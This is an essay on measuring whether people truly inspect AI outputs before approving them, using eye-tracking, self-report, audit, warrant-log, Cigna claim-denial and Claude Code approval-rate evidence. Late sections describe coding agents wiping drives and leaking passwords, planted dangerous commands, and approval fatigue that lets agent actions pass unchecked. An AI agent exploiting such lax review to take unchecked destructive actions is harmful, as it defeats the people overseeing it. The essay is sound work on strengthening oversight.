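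Evidence from everyday screening is still encouraging. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* (Conti, Capetti and colleagues, 2026) describes the MASAI trial, which randomly assigned women to standard screening by two radiologists or to screening in which an AI score decided whether one or two read the mammogram. Screening detected 244 cancers in the AI-supported group and 203 in the standard group, with no increase in false positives and almost half the reading work. The trial did not track radiologists' eyes, but those in the AI-supported group read each mammogram first without the AI's marks and then with them, which preserved an independent look.

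*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* separates two effects that an overall accuracy figure combines. Three radiologists assessed mammograms from 379 women with cancer and 379 without, first unaided and then with AI six weeks later. With AI, their catch rate fell from 81% to 75% and their false alarm rate fell from 33% to 14%. In signal detection terms, they became better at telling cancer from healthy tissue (d′ rose from about 1.3 to 1.8) but also more reluctant to flag it (the criterion rose from about −0.2 to 0.2). A hospital might welcome this change if it wants fewer needless recalls, but should worry if it employs radiologists to catch what the AI misses.

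Reviewing a report that an AI has already filled in is the case closest to approving a finished AI output. *Effect of Reporting Mode and Clinical Experience on Radiologists' Gaze* (Khoobi, von der Stueck et al., 2025) tracked the gaze of eight readers, from medical students to radiologists in training, as they reported on 35 chest X-rays. They took 88 seconds per image when writing freely, 37 seconds with a blank form and 25 seconds with a form filled in by an AI model, which they could accept or change. The filled-in form saved 12 seconds per image compared with the blank one, but time spent looking at the X-ray fell by only about 4 seconds. That drop was not statistically significant, though a study of eight readers could easily have missed a real decline.

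The readers' agreement with a panel of experts was 0.60 with the blank form and 0.71 with the filled-in one, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The AI model alone scored 0.81, so the readers had evidently not just accepted its answers. Khoobi and colleagues take the gap as a sign of critical engagement, but the readers' changes made the reports less accurate on average.

### Reading without taking anything in

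People can read a whole page without absorbing any of it. *Eye Movements During Mindless Reading* (Reichle, Reineberg and Schooler, 2010) describes how the eyes move when this happens. Four people read Jane Austen's *Sense and Sensibility* over many sessions while an eye tracker recorded their eye movements. They reported whenever they noticed their minds wandering, and the researchers also interrupted them at intervals to ask.

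During mindless reading, the readers' eyes kept moving across the text, but their fixations were longer than in normal reading and depended less on the words. Someone who is following a text pauses longer on a rare word than on a common one, and this difference shrinks when the mind wanders. Eye movements became especially erratic just before people noticed that they had drifted off.

Long fixations on text can mean that the reader is thinking hard or not thinking about the text at all. Software could in principle tell the two apart by checking whether fixations last longer on harder words. However, Reichle and colleagues found this difference by comparing many fixations, and a reviewer may fixate only a few times on the line that matters.

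A gaze path over a page is also weaker evidence of inspection than a gaze path over an X-ray. People read text line by line, and a practised reader can do this out of habit, so a lawyer whose eyes move evenly down a contract could be weighing each clause or thinking about something else. An X-ray has no set viewing order, so when a radiologist looks back at a faint shadow several times, something about it probably drew their attention, and the path shows a little of what they noticed.

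Many faults in text also depend on how two passages relate. The faulty billing code described earlier looked reasonable until the reader compared it with the requirements. A recording can show that someone looked at both passages, but not that they noticed the conflict.

### Programmers checking code

In the coding-agent experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants wore smart glasses that tracked their eyes. They made 147 fixations per minute in attempts that fixed the hidden defect and 167 in attempts that failed, and their eyes made shorter jumps in the successful attempts. The overall difference probably reflected which people tended to succeed, rather than how people's eyes behaved when they checked well. The 16 participants who fixed one hidden defect and missed another made 7.4 more fixations per minute when they succeeded.

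After allowing for time on the task and other factors, the researchers could not establish that the fixation rate predicted success. Time on the task was a much stronger predictor. These results cover general eye movements over a whole task, so they do not show whether looking at the faulty line itself would have been a better sign. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment by Chandrika and colleagues which suggests that it might be, since people found more bugs the longer they looked at faulty code.

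Khojah and colleagues studied how reviewers behave when they believe AI wrote the code. Thirty-two practitioners from 20 organisations reviewed four Python files averaging 77 lines. The researchers labelled some passages as AI-generated, although people had written all of them, and swapped the labels between participants so that the same passage appeared with and without the label. Participants looked longer at labelled passages. The label added about 5 seconds on a six-line passage that normally took about 15 seconds, and about 15 seconds, or 60%, on a more complex 25-line passage.

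Yet the jumps between fixations stayed the same length. Khojah and colleagues treat short jumps as a sign of close reading, and conclude that reviewers spent more time on the labelled code but did not review it more thoroughly. This goes a little too far, since reading a passage twice at the same pace is arguably a more thorough review. The labels also included the prompt that had supposedly produced the code. Fourteen participants used the prompt in their review, and some looked back and forth between it and the code to see whether they matched. Some of the extra time may have gone into this useful check. The files contained planted faults, but the researchers did not score who found them, so we don't know whether the extra looking improved anyone's review.

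Earlier results on AI-written code differ. In *How Readable is Model-generated Code?*, Al Madi (2022) found that 21 programmers gave less visual attention to code from GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, than to code written by people, and warned of complacency. *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code* (2024) found that developers who checked AI-written code often looked back and forth between the code and its comments. Al Madi compared different pieces of code, while Khojah and colleagues compared identical code with and without a label, so their results do not strictly conflict. Programmers may also have grown warier of AI-written code since 2022.

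Labels unrelated to AI can also shift attention. In *An Eye for Trust*, Yabesi, Amini and colleagues (2026) asked 37 students to review six patches (small code changes) to a Java program, and varied the priority stated for each patch. The students put more visual effort into patches marked as high priority and rated their quality higher, but accepted them no more often.

Some developers are nevertheless building tools on the assumption that gaze can indicate the quality of a review. *GazePrinter* (2026) describes one prototype, iReview, that tries to predict how good a code review is from the programmer's gaze and variations in heart rate.

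### Eye tracking at work

Laboratories control viewing conditions and restrict who takes part to get usable recordings. Khoobi and colleagues prevented their readers from zooming or moving the X-rays, Khojah and colleagues kept the lighting and screen brightness constant, and Dissanayake and colleagues recruited only people who could work without prescription glasses. Even with precautions, some recordings are still unusable. Matsumoto and colleagues calibrated their tracker on 16 points before every session and accepted any recording that captured more than half of the gaze samples, but for one radiologist only 74 of 96 images had acceptable recordings from both sessions.

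Missing data matter especially when an employer wants to show that a reviewer did *not* look at the text. If the tracker loses the reviewer's eyes for ten seconds, the recording contains no gaze on the text, just as it would if the reviewer had been looking out of the window. An employer needs to establish that the tracker was working during a gap before treating it as evidence of rubber-stamping.

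A webcam would remove the need for special equipment. *GAZEAIDE* (Albarazi, Zakharov and colleagues, 2026) presents a free research tool that uses one to estimate which parts of the code a developer looks at and for how long. The paper suggests using the tool to show developers what they have viewed and to guide code review. *GazeCopilot* (2025) describes tracking with built-in webcams as accurate, but checking a review demands more precision than most uses. If lines of code are half a centimetre apart and the reviewer sits 60 cm from the screen, an error of one degree moves the estimated gaze by two lines, and an error of three degrees moves it by six. With a three-degree error, a recording could still show that someone looked at a long function, but not that they looked at the one line in it that deletes a folder.

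The recordings are also sensitive. GAZEAIDE stores the on-screen text with the viewing history, because a position on the screen means little without it. *GazeCopilot* warns that such recordings can expose a company's private code and reveal how a developer solves problems. *EyeMulator* (2025), which uses gaze data to train AI models, discourages using its methods to assess or track individual developers and names workplace surveillance as a risk. But checking whether a particular reviewer inspected a particular item requires a record of that individual's gaze.

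Finally, people may behave differently when they know a camera is tracking their eyes. Khojah and colleagues acknowledge this possibility in their experiment, in which a researcher sat in the room facing away from the participant. Matsumoto and colleagues told their radiologists about the eye tracking but not its purpose. An employer who used gaze to verify approvals probably couldn't keep the purpose secret for long. Some reviewers might then read more carefully, at least for a while. Others could learn to move their eyes down every page without thinking about the text, as in mindless reading, and then click "approve".

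## What reviewers say about their own checking

Asking reviewers whether they checked an item is far cheaper than tracking their eyes, but their answers can be wrong. Some reviewers never knew where their attention went, and some misremember how much they checked, especially if the question covers weeks of work. Others know they skipped the check and have a reason to hide it. Promising anonymity may persuade reviewers to admit skipping a check, but it doesn't help those who never knew where their attention went to answer accurately.

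### Where people think they looked

People move their eyes three or four times a second and remember very little about where they looked. In a 2016 experiment by Võ, Aizenman and Wolfe, people looked at a picture and then tried to mark where they had looked. They did better than chance, but no better than when they guessed where a friend would look in the same picture (Wolfe, 2021, *Visual Perception*). They may have picked out the interesting parts and assumed they had looked there.

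*Even if I showed you where you looked* (2017) describes an attempt to help people remember where they had looked. Seventeen people searched "Where's Waldo?" pictures for three seconds at a time, and on a third of the trials they then clicked on twelve places where they thought they had just looked. The researchers drew circles around the clicks and around the real fixations, and found that they overlapped by 26%, compared with 21% expected by chance and a best achievable score of 66%. On half of the trials, a bright spot followed the person's gaze across a dimmed picture to show them where they were looking, but this raised the overlap only to 28%.

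In *People are unable to recognize or report on their own eye movements*, Clarke, Mahon and colleagues had people search crowded cartoon scenes for a particular person or object. Later, the participants saw each scene again with two gaze paths drawn on it, their own and the previous participant's, and had to say which was theirs. Participants did no better than chance when both people had been searching for the same thing. They scored best, 77%, when the other person had been looking for something else, which they could have worked out from where the path led. In a simpler test, people moved their eyes once, towards a cross, and watched a replay half a second later, but they still couldn't tell their own eye movement from a stranger's.

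Another of the team's experiments resembles asking reviewers whether they looked at something. People viewed photographs for three seconds each, named about five objects they remembered, and then said whether they had looked directly at a particular object. They said yes 14% of the time for objects they had neither looked at nor named, 33% for objects they had looked at but not named, and 63% for objects they had named without looking directly at them. Their answers depended more on what they remembered of the scene than on where they had looked.

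A reviewer who remembers that a summary mentioned a dose may therefore sincerely report having checked it. Asking "What was the dose?" would reveal more, but it tests memory, and someone who checked the number carefully in the morning may have forgotten it by the afternoon. These experiments all used pictures or simple shapes. People reviewing a document may do somewhat better, because they can at least remember which page they reached.

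People also misjudge how much of an item they have covered. Wolfe describes an experiment in which observers searching simulated three-dimensional breast images overestimated how much of the volume they had examined. People who think they have searched everything will stop looking. In *Under-exploration of Three-Dimensional Images Leads to Search Errors for Small Salient Targets*, Lago, Jonnalagadda and colleagues found that telling observers to search for longer prevented 75% of the misses of small targets, with no increase in false alarms.

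### Noticing that the AI has got worse

Organisations also rely on reviewers to report when an AI system starts to fail. A randomised trial published in *npj Digital Medicine* in November 2026 tested whether physicians would. *A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) reports that 48 physicians classified heart sounds with help from an AI system while the researchers lowered its reliability in steps, from 90% to 60%, 50% and 0%. In the last step, the researchers also mismatched the audio and visual cues. The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%.

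Six of the 48 physicians (12.5%) volunteered that the system had got worse, and 18 (37.5%) said so when the researchers asked directly. A hospital that surveyed its physicians would therefore still not have learned of the decline from most of them.

The physicians' decisions were more informative than their comments. The reliability of 0% in the last block suggests that the AI was wrong in every case. If so, each correct answer went against its advice, and the physicians must have disagreed with it in more than half of those cases. Yet most of them didn't report a decline.

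One group formed its own view of each heart sound before seeing the AI's answer, a common proposal for keeping people independent, but this did not improve performance. In the last block, this group was right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for the physicians who saw the AI's answer first. The whole trial had 48 people, so some of that gap may be chance, but the result does not support the idea that forming a view first is enough. The trial took place in a laboratory and tested a single skill, and 38% of the participants were still in training. The AI also failed more abruptly than most systems do in practice. A sudden failure should be easier to notice than a gradual one, so this difference gives little reason to expect better checking in real use.

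People are also poor judges of how much an AI has influenced them. *Why expertise won't protect you from AI's influence* (Requarth, 2026) describes an experiment in which people wrote essays on issues such as the death penalty while an AI suggested biased ways to complete their sentences. Their opinions moved towards the AI's bias, and most of them did not notice. Warning them beforehand made no difference.

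Experience doesn't necessarily help. In another experiment that Requarth describes, researchers altered the asking prices in property listings and showed them to estate agents and students. The altered prices swayed the agents just as much as the students. The students admitted this, but the agents largely denied it and said they had relied on the property's features, the neighbourhood and their professional judgement. An experienced reviewer who says the AI's recommendation played no part in a decision may likewise be sincere but mistaken.

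### Remembering how much one checked

Surveys often ask about habits over weeks or months, so the answers also depend on memory. *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Discrepancies* (Parry, Davidson and colleagues, 2021) combined 44 studies, with about 52,000 participants in total, that compared people's reports of their use of phones, social media and other digital media with automatic logs of that use. The correlation between the two measures was 0.38, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. If both measures roughly follow a bell curve, a person who reports more use than another really is the heavier user about 62% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

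The averages were unreliable too. In 49 comparisons, the average self-report came within 5% of the logged average only three times. It was too high in 23 comparisons and too low in 23, so researchers can't correct for the error by assuming people always exaggerate. The correlation was even weaker (0.25) for questions about how problematic people's use was. Asking reviewers whether they check "carefully enough" may have the same drawback, because the answer depends on their standards as well as their behaviour.

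Parry and colleagues explain that people struggle to recall things they do often in everyday life, and that media use consists of many brief interactions. Approving a coding agent's commands is similar. Someone who answered 60 permission prompts between other tasks on Tuesday is unlikely to remember on Friday how many they read. A doctor who reviews two long AI-written reports a week should find it much easier to remember how many they read, so the findings on media use may be too pessimistic for that kind of work.

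People can also misjudge work they have just finished. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which experienced software developers believed that AI tools had made them faster, although they had taken 19% longer. In another, people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than people without one but were more likely to believe it was secure.

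### Auditors who sign for work they have not done

Auditors checking a company's accounts work through a list of procedures and sign off each one when they complete it. Signing off without doing the required work, known as premature or false sign-off, is much the same as rubber-stamping an AI output. Audit researchers have studied it for decades, mostly by asking auditors about it.

The answers depend on how researchers ask. *Premature Signing-Off of Audit Procedures* (Raghunathan, 1991) used a questionnaire to survey staff at the Big Eight, then the largest accounting firms, and concluded that premature sign-offs were not uncommon but did not appear to be frequent. *A Comparative Examination of Auditor Premature Sign-Offs* (Reckers, Wheeler and Wong-On-Wing, 1997) compared direct questions with randomised response, which hides what each person is admitting. With randomised response, over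 78% of auditors admitted to premature sign-offs, and the average was almost ten a year. Auditors who answered direct questions reported significantly fewer.

Randomised response works by mixing the sensitive question with a harmless one. Suppose each auditor privately draws a card from a pack. On 70% of the cards is the question "How many times last year did you sign off work you hadn't finished?" On the other 30% is "How many times last year did you go to the cinema?" The auditor writes down a number without revealing which card they drew. An answer of 12 might come from a keen filmgoer, so it incriminates nobody. But the researchers know the mix of cards and can find out the average number of cinema visits from a separate group. If p is the share of cards with the sensitive question, then

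average answer = p × average sign-offs + (1 − p) × average cinema visits

If the average answer is 8.2 and people go to the cinema an average of four times a year, the average number of premature sign-offs is (8.2 − 0.3 × 4)/0.7 = 10.

Ordinary anonymity is simpler, because the researchers only have to leave names off the form. But it works only if people believe they are anonymous, and in a team of six, a job title and years of service may be enough to identify someone. Randomised response protects people even if the researcher knows who wrote each number. However, with this mix of cards, a survey needs roughly twice as many people to produce an equally precise estimate. It also measures only the group, so a manager could learn that rubber-stamping is common in a department, but not whether a particular reviewer inspected a particular item.

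The higher admission rate is probably closer to the truth, because few auditors have a motive to invent misconduct. But people who misunderstand the cards can distort the result.

Another way to reduce the incentive to lie is to ask people about their colleagues. *The organizational response to the discovery of false sign-off* reports a survey that asked auditors what cases they had discovered and how they responded. Earlier research had suggested that false sign-off persists partly because firms do too little to discourage it when they find it. Asking about colleagues misses every case that nobody discovered, and may count a case more than once if several colleagues know about it.

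An auditor with too few hours can skip a procedure and sign it off anyway, or do it and leave some of the hours off the timesheet. *The Impact of Time Budget and Time Deadline Pressures on Audit Behaviour*, a survey of auditors at Britain's four largest firms, treats premature sign-off and under-reported hours as two signs of the same problem. In *Auditor Responses to Cost Controls*, Pierce and Sweeney (2003) asked auditors in Ireland about both under-reported time and behaviour that threatens the quality of an audit. A record of review time that the reviewer fills in is therefore still a self-report, and time pressure can distort it.

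### Ticking "I agree"

In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2016) invited 543 undergraduates to join NameDrop, a fictitious social network. A "quick join" option let the students accept the privacy policy without opening it, and 74% chose it. The others opened the policy and spent an average of 73 seconds on a text that takes about half an hour to read.

Every student then had to open the terms of service, which take 15 to 17 minutes to read. They spent an average of 51 seconds on them, and 93% accepted. A few slow readers raised that average. *Older Adults and "the Biggest Lie on the Internet"* (Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch, 2022) gives their median time as 14 seconds, which is long enough to read about 60 words.

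One clause the researchers had planted in the terms allowed NameDrop to share users' data with the US National Security Agency and with employers. In another, which Sovern quotes in *Students Agree to Give Up First Born Child to Join Social Network*, users "agree to immediately assign their first-born child" to the company. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch report that 98% of the students missed these clauses.

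A student who accepted the terms may still have read the clause about the child. Sophos News (2016) pointed out that the clause was legally unenforceable, so a student might have found it funny and accepted anyway. The reading times make this unlikely for most of them. Students who refused the terms also spent 90 seconds longer on them, on average, than those who accepted.

Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch repeated the experiment with 500 Americans aged 50 or over, who believed they were evaluating the site before its launch. This time the privacy policy allowed NameDrop to switch on users' cameras and microphones without further notice, and the terms required users to hand over a kidney or another "redundant organ".

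| | Students | Aged 50 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted the privacy policy without opening it | 74% | 77.6% |
| Average time on the privacy policy, if opened | 73 seconds | about 70 seconds |
| Average time on the terms of service | 51 seconds | 81 seconds |
| Accepted the privacy policy | 97% | 91.4% |
| Accepted the terms of service | 93% | 83.4% |

People describe their habits quite differently. In a survey cited in the second paper, 65% of people over 50 said they read privacy policies. The comparison is loose, because the survey covered different people and asked about policies in general, and joining a website for a study may seem less important than joining a real one. But researchers found similar behavior on real websites when they tracked more than 48,000 visitors to software companies' sites. Fewer than 0.2% opened the terms of service.

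The way a website presents the text also matters. In a 2013 experiment described in the same paper, almost 80% of people who saw only a link to a policy ticked the box without opening it. People who saw the 451-word policy itself spent close to a minute on it. That is about half the time needed to read it properly, but far more than the 14 seconds the students spent on a text nearly ten times as long.

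A professional who reviews AI output has a duty to check it and more to lose than a student joining a social network, so the NameDrop percentages don't carry over. But if reviewers can't continue without ticking "I have reviewed this", both careful and careless reviewers will tick it. The tick is therefore very weak evidence that they inspected anything, though it may make someone accountable for the approval.

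### Why developers approve without looking

Self-report is much more useful for finding out why people skip checks than whether they skip them. An approval log can show that a developer accepted a command, but only the developer can explain what they didn't understand about it, or why they thought it was safe to approve without checking.

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners who use AI agents and then surveyed another 115. Practitioners mostly understood an agent through what they could see, such as its output, the changes it made and its logs. They were much less sure what data it used and what it did out of view. How closely they examined a request depended on their trust in the agent, the importance of the task, the time available and the consequences of a mistake. The researchers warn tool makers not to treat repeated approvals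 as a stable preference, because the approvals may reflect fatigue. They also point out that a developer who rejects a command may be rejecting only that command or the whole approach, and that permission systems often don't distinguish between the two.

The interviews can show which reasons exist but not how common each one is, because the sample was eighteen people, some of them recruited through the researchers' own contacts. The last two interviews produced no new themes, which suggests that the team had heard most of what people like these would say.

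Wu and colleagues report a survey of 203 developers from August and September 2026, in which 64% said they often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. For individual types of action, the share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for connecting to the internet or outside services. The habit was only slightly less common among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code (61%) than among the rest (67%). A manager who asks "Do you review the agent's work carefully?" could therefore get an honest yes from someone who often approves some of the agent's actions without close review.

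These admissions are more believable than assurances would be. Developers have little reason to tell a researcher that they are less careful than they are, so the true share may well be higher than 64%. But some of these developers may have chosen sensibly what to check.

Comparisons between groups are harder to interpret. Among developers who knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% said they often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for how often and how long people had used agents. Knowing about the risks may not make people more careful, or developers who follow security news may be more aware of their own lapses or more willing to admit them. A survey can't separate these explanations, and Wu and colleagues note that their figures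 reflect respondents' perceptions, not observed behavior.

The team also had to establish whether people had read the survey. Of the 583 responses, they discarded 27 for failing questions planted to test attention, five because the respondents identified themselves as bots or language models, and 251 because the respondents had finished too quickly. They later removed an answer that began "A strong survey response would be:". They used response times and planted checks to decide which self-reports to trust, and an organisation could collect the same kinds of evidence about its reviewers.

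Fifty-five percent of the developers found it difficult to review large changes or changes across several files, and 51% found it difficult to spot problems in code that looked plausible. Of those who answered, 69% agreed that line-by-line review couldn't keep up with the amount of code agents produce. One developer wanted the agent to "clearly explain what it changed before asking me to approve it".

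Reviewers' complaints about approval prompts are easier to trust than their explanations of their own decisions, because other people can check the complaints. If a developer says that the prompt for `npm test` doesn't show the script the command will run, anyone can open the prompt and look. A developer who says "I approved it because I trusted the agent" may be wrong about the reason, as were the estate agents who gave plausible explanations and denied that the asking price had influenced them.

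## Logs of review time and approval rates

Self-reports depend on what reviewers remember and are willing to admit. Logs avoid both problems because software records reviewers' actions as they happen. A review tool could record much more than the final click, at little cost and without a camera.

| Record | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Opening the item | Nobody inspected an item that nobody opened | People open items without reading them |
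| Time from opening to decision | A very short time rules out a full reading | The reviewer may have spent a long time on something else |
| Scrolling | Text that never reached the screen went unread | Scrolling to the end takes a second or two |
| Expanding details, such as the script behind a command | The reviewer looked for more than the summary | A reviewer who already knows the script has no need to open it |
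| Edits | The reviewer read at least the edited passage | The rest may be unread |
| Approvals and rejections | The reviewer sometimes says no | Nobody knows how many items deserved a no |
| Reversals | Someone noticed a problem after the decision | People can't reverse mistakes they never notice |

As with gaze, logs are usually better evidence of what a reviewer did not do than of what they did.

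### The minimum-time test

Reading takes time, so the length of a review limits how much text the reviewer can have read. Adults read English non-fiction silently at about 238 words a minute on average, according to a review of 190 studies that de Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley (2025) cite in *Unwarranted Warrants?*, a study of how long judges spend on search warrants. At that speed, a 1,200-word report written by an AI system takes about five minutes to read. A reviewer who approves it after 20 seconds has had time for about 80 words:

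words read ≤ reading speed × time = 238 × 20/60 ≈ 79

Some people read much faster than average, so a fair test should assume a high reading speed. The fastest speed de Figueiredo and colleagues considered was 650 words a minute, which is closer to skimming. At that speed, a reviewer could cover about 217 words in 20 seconds, less than a fifth of the report, so a reviewer who claims to have read all of it in that time is almost certainly wrong.

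A reviewer who says they checked only the risky part may well be telling the truth. A diagnosis, a dose and a list of allergies can fit in eighty words, so a 20-second approval may be proper if the hospital has agreed that reviewers need to check only those. To test the reviewer's claim, the hospital would have to count the words in the parts that reviewers must check and record whether those parts appeared on the screen.

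A long review time doesn't prove that the reviewer inspected the output, because someone who has a report open for five minutes may be reading it or answering email. A short time can also mislead if the reviewer already knew the content. A colleague might have sent them the report that morning, or a developer who has been watching an agent work may know which command is coming before the prompt appears.

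Review time is also of little use for judging approvals of very short items such as `npm test`, because the information that matters is not in the prompt. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, from wiped drives to leaked passwords. They judged that user review had contributed to the problem in 105 of them. In 80 of those cases the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt gave too little information for a sound decision (some cases fell into both groups). A developer could study such a prompt for a minute and learn nothing more, so a useful log would record whether they opened the script that the command runs.

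### Search warrants in Utah

Police officers in Utah apply for search warrants through an electronic system. The officer submits an affidavit, a sworn statement explaining why a search is justified, and a judge on call reads it and approves or denies the warrant. The system records to the second when the officer submitted the affidavit, when the judge first opened it and when the judge decided. De Figueiredo and colleagues know of no other state that records when the judge opened the affidavit. Without that record, nobody can separate the time a judge spent on an application from the time the application waited in a queue.

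The team analysed 33,465 reviews from March 2017 to January 2020. Judges approved 93% of applications at the first attempt and 98% eventually, excluding those that officers withdrew. The median review took 3 minutes and 3 seconds. The median approval took 2 minutes and 50 seconds, and a tenth of approvals took less than a minute. The electronic system probably didn't cause this speed, because researchers in a 1985 study that the team describes observed 84 warrant proceedings and found a median of 2 minutes and 12 seconds.

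The median approved affidavit had 979 words. A judge would have to read about 345 words a minute to finish it in the median approval time, which is fast but plausible for someone who regularly reads such documents. The fastest approvals are harder to explain. A judge reading 650 words a minute can read about 620 words in 57 seconds, and more than three-quarters of the affidavits were longer than that. Judges may have approved the shortest affidavits fastest, so the team compared each approval time with the length of that affidavit. A substantial share of approvals were still too fast for a full reading.

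Judges and academics objected that much of an affidavit is standard wording that an experienced judge can skip. The team therefore used a language model to pick out the facts of each case, which had a median length of 465 words. A judge reading at a leisurely 164 words a minute could finish that many in the median approval time. The typical approval therefore left enough time to read the facts carefully, but many approvals did not.

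The researchers tested other innocent explanations for the short approval times. Warrants to test the blood of suspected drunk drivers follow a template, but excluding them raised the median approval time only to 3 minutes and 11 seconds. Excluding affidavits that closely resembled another one lowered the median slightly. Counting only first submissions, which judges had not seen before, made almost no difference.

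In the study, the length of an affidavit had almost no correlation with the time a judge took to approve it (0.069). De Figueiredo and colleagues conclude that the two had no meaningful relationship on average, though length did matter in analyses that controlled for other factors. The correlation is probably misleading, because a few extreme times can distort it. The longest approval in the data they used lasted 43 hours, presumably because a judge left the file open. The medians for different types of crime give a different impression.

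| Type of crime | Median length (words) | Median approval time | Words per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motor vehicle | 659 | 1 min 58 s | 335 |
| Property | 1,149 | 3 min 22 s | 341 |
| Violent | 1,190 | 3 min 17 s | 362 |
| Other | 1,403 | 3 min 25 s | 411 |
| Vice and morals | 1,416 | 3 min 49 s | 371 |

The last column is one median divided by another, so it is only a rough guide. But judges generally spent longer on the types of warrant with longer affidavits, as they would if they were reading or at least skimming the affidavits.

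Judges took much longer over denials, with a median of 6 minutes and 54 seconds. They may have read closely only after something caught their attention. But a judge who denies an application must also give a reason, and the recorded time includes doing so. The denied affidavits may also have been longer, but nobody can check because the state did not keep them.

### Idle screens and averages

Utah's judiciary disputes the findings. In KSL NewsRadio's *Researchers question time spent approving search warrants. Utah Judiciary disagrees with conclusions* (2026), the judiciary says it warned the researchers about errors in the data almost a year before publication, and that by its own figures judges spend an average of about 12 minutes on each warrant.

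An average review time of 12 minutes and a median of three can both be correct. In the researchers' own data, the average was nearly 23 minutes, but it fell to nine after they removed 17 reviews that had lasted more than 60 hours, the longest of them 126 days. A few files left open and forgotten can greatly raise the average but barely change the median, so the median better shows how long a judge usually takes.

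The complaint about errors is harder to assess. Some judges said the software had logged them out in the middle of a review, which could have restarted the timer and made the review look shorter than it was. De Figueiredo and colleagues looked for signs of this and found none, but they say their copy of the data would probably not have shown it.

A review tool can reduce the problem of idle screens by pausing the clock when the reviewer hasn't touched the mouse or keyboard for a while. But this can undercount reading time, since a person reading a dense page may not touch anything for two minutes. Including idle time is safer for the minimum-time test. The total then overstates reading time, so if even that total is too short, the reviewer can't have read everything on that screen.

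### Differences between judges

Some Utah judges approved nearly every application, while others in the same district approved less than 80%. De Figueiredo and colleagues see this as evidence that the average judge does not rubber-stamp, but they suspect that the judges who approve nearly everything may treat review as a formality.

That suspicion assumes the judges received similar applications. Several officers told the researchers that they often held an application back until a more favourable judge came on duty. If officers save their weakest applications for lenient judges, those judges are even more lenient than their approval rates suggest. In other workplaces, a manager might give the most doubtful items to the strictest reviewer, whose low approval rate would then exaggerate how strict they are.

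The researchers couldn't tell from review times whether judges had approved applications that they should have denied, so they read 231 approved warrants chosen at random. They found several with missing or very thin grounds. In one, a judge allowed police to take DNA from two people because officers had found a stolen gun under a car seat, although the affidavit didn't explain what the DNA would show.

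### Insurance denials at Cigna

The American health insurer Cigna uses a system called PXDX, which checks whether a test or treatment is on the list the company accepts for the patient's diagnosis. If it isn't, the system marks the claim for denial and a company doctor signs the denial. Many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds.

ProPublica and The Capitol Forum obtained internal records showing that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor said of signing denials in batches, "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time."

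Time per item is hard to interpret when reviewers sign off on items in batches. A doctor who signs 50 denials together after a minute has spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each, whether they studied one claim closely or none. A careful reviewer might also read 20 items over an hour and then approve them all within five seconds. A log that recorded only the approvals would make this look like rubber-stamping, so the log also needs to show when the reviewer opened each item.

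The number of claims a doctor denies is more revealing than the average time per claim, because batching can't distort it. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in January and February 2022. Working eight hours every weekday on nothing else, this doctor would have had about ten seconds per claim, which isn't enough to open a patient's file, read it and compare it with the company's policy.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said PXDX speeds up payment for certain routine screenings and doesn't deny anyone treatment, because the reviews happen after patients have received care. When the reporters asked whether the system lets doctors reject claims without examining them, Cigna called that description "incorrect" but repeatedly declined to elaborate. But Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team created the system, told the reporters that no doctor or nurse reviews these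 claims. Together with the logs and the former doctors' accounts, his statement is strong evidence of rubber-stamping.

Muney also argued that the system identifies claims Cigna has a right to deny. He could be right about most of them, since a doctor can approve a correct decision without inspecting it. But an outside reviewer overturned at least one denial, for a blood test for vitamin D deficiency, and Cigna paid.

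Patients have sued Cigna, alleging in *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025) that its doctors denied thousands of claims "without meaningful medical review". According to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025), a federal judge let part of the case proceed but dismissed the legal claims that Cigna had wrongly denied the plaintiffs' benefits, while allowing the plaintiffs to try again. Both sides were still gathering evidence in August 2026, when they asked for more time in *Joint Stipulation* (2026).

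### Approval rates in Claude Code

In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and in August it reported 97%. Users may have become less careful, the agent may have proposed fewer bad commands, or the two figures may cover different groups of users.

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* links the high rate to approval fatigue. Gomes and McPeak describe the same problem, writing for Cursor, which makes a competing coding agent. An overall approval rate can't show fatigue because it doesn't show how decisions change during a session. An experiment that Anthropic commissioned provides better evidence. Testers blocked about 17% of planted dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Both companies also offer automatic review as an alternative to the prompts, so they have a reason to stress the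 weaknesses of human review.

Anthropic's August post suggests that a 97% approval rate means many users are clicking by reflex, though it accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. Another Anthropic test suggests that nearly all commands are safe: the company's automatic reviewer blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents, and Anthropic counts those blocks as false alarms. If fewer than 1% of commands are dangerous, someone who rejected only those would approve more than 99%, so a 97% approval rate is low by that standard.

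Users also reject commands for reasons unrelated to danger, such as when the agent edits the wrong file or chooses a slow method. The 3% of prompts that users reject could therefore include most of the dangerous commands or almost none.

Claude Code can also present a plan for approval, and users reject 39% of these plans. This makes it less likely that they approve commands simply because they trust the agent or find it awkward to refuse.

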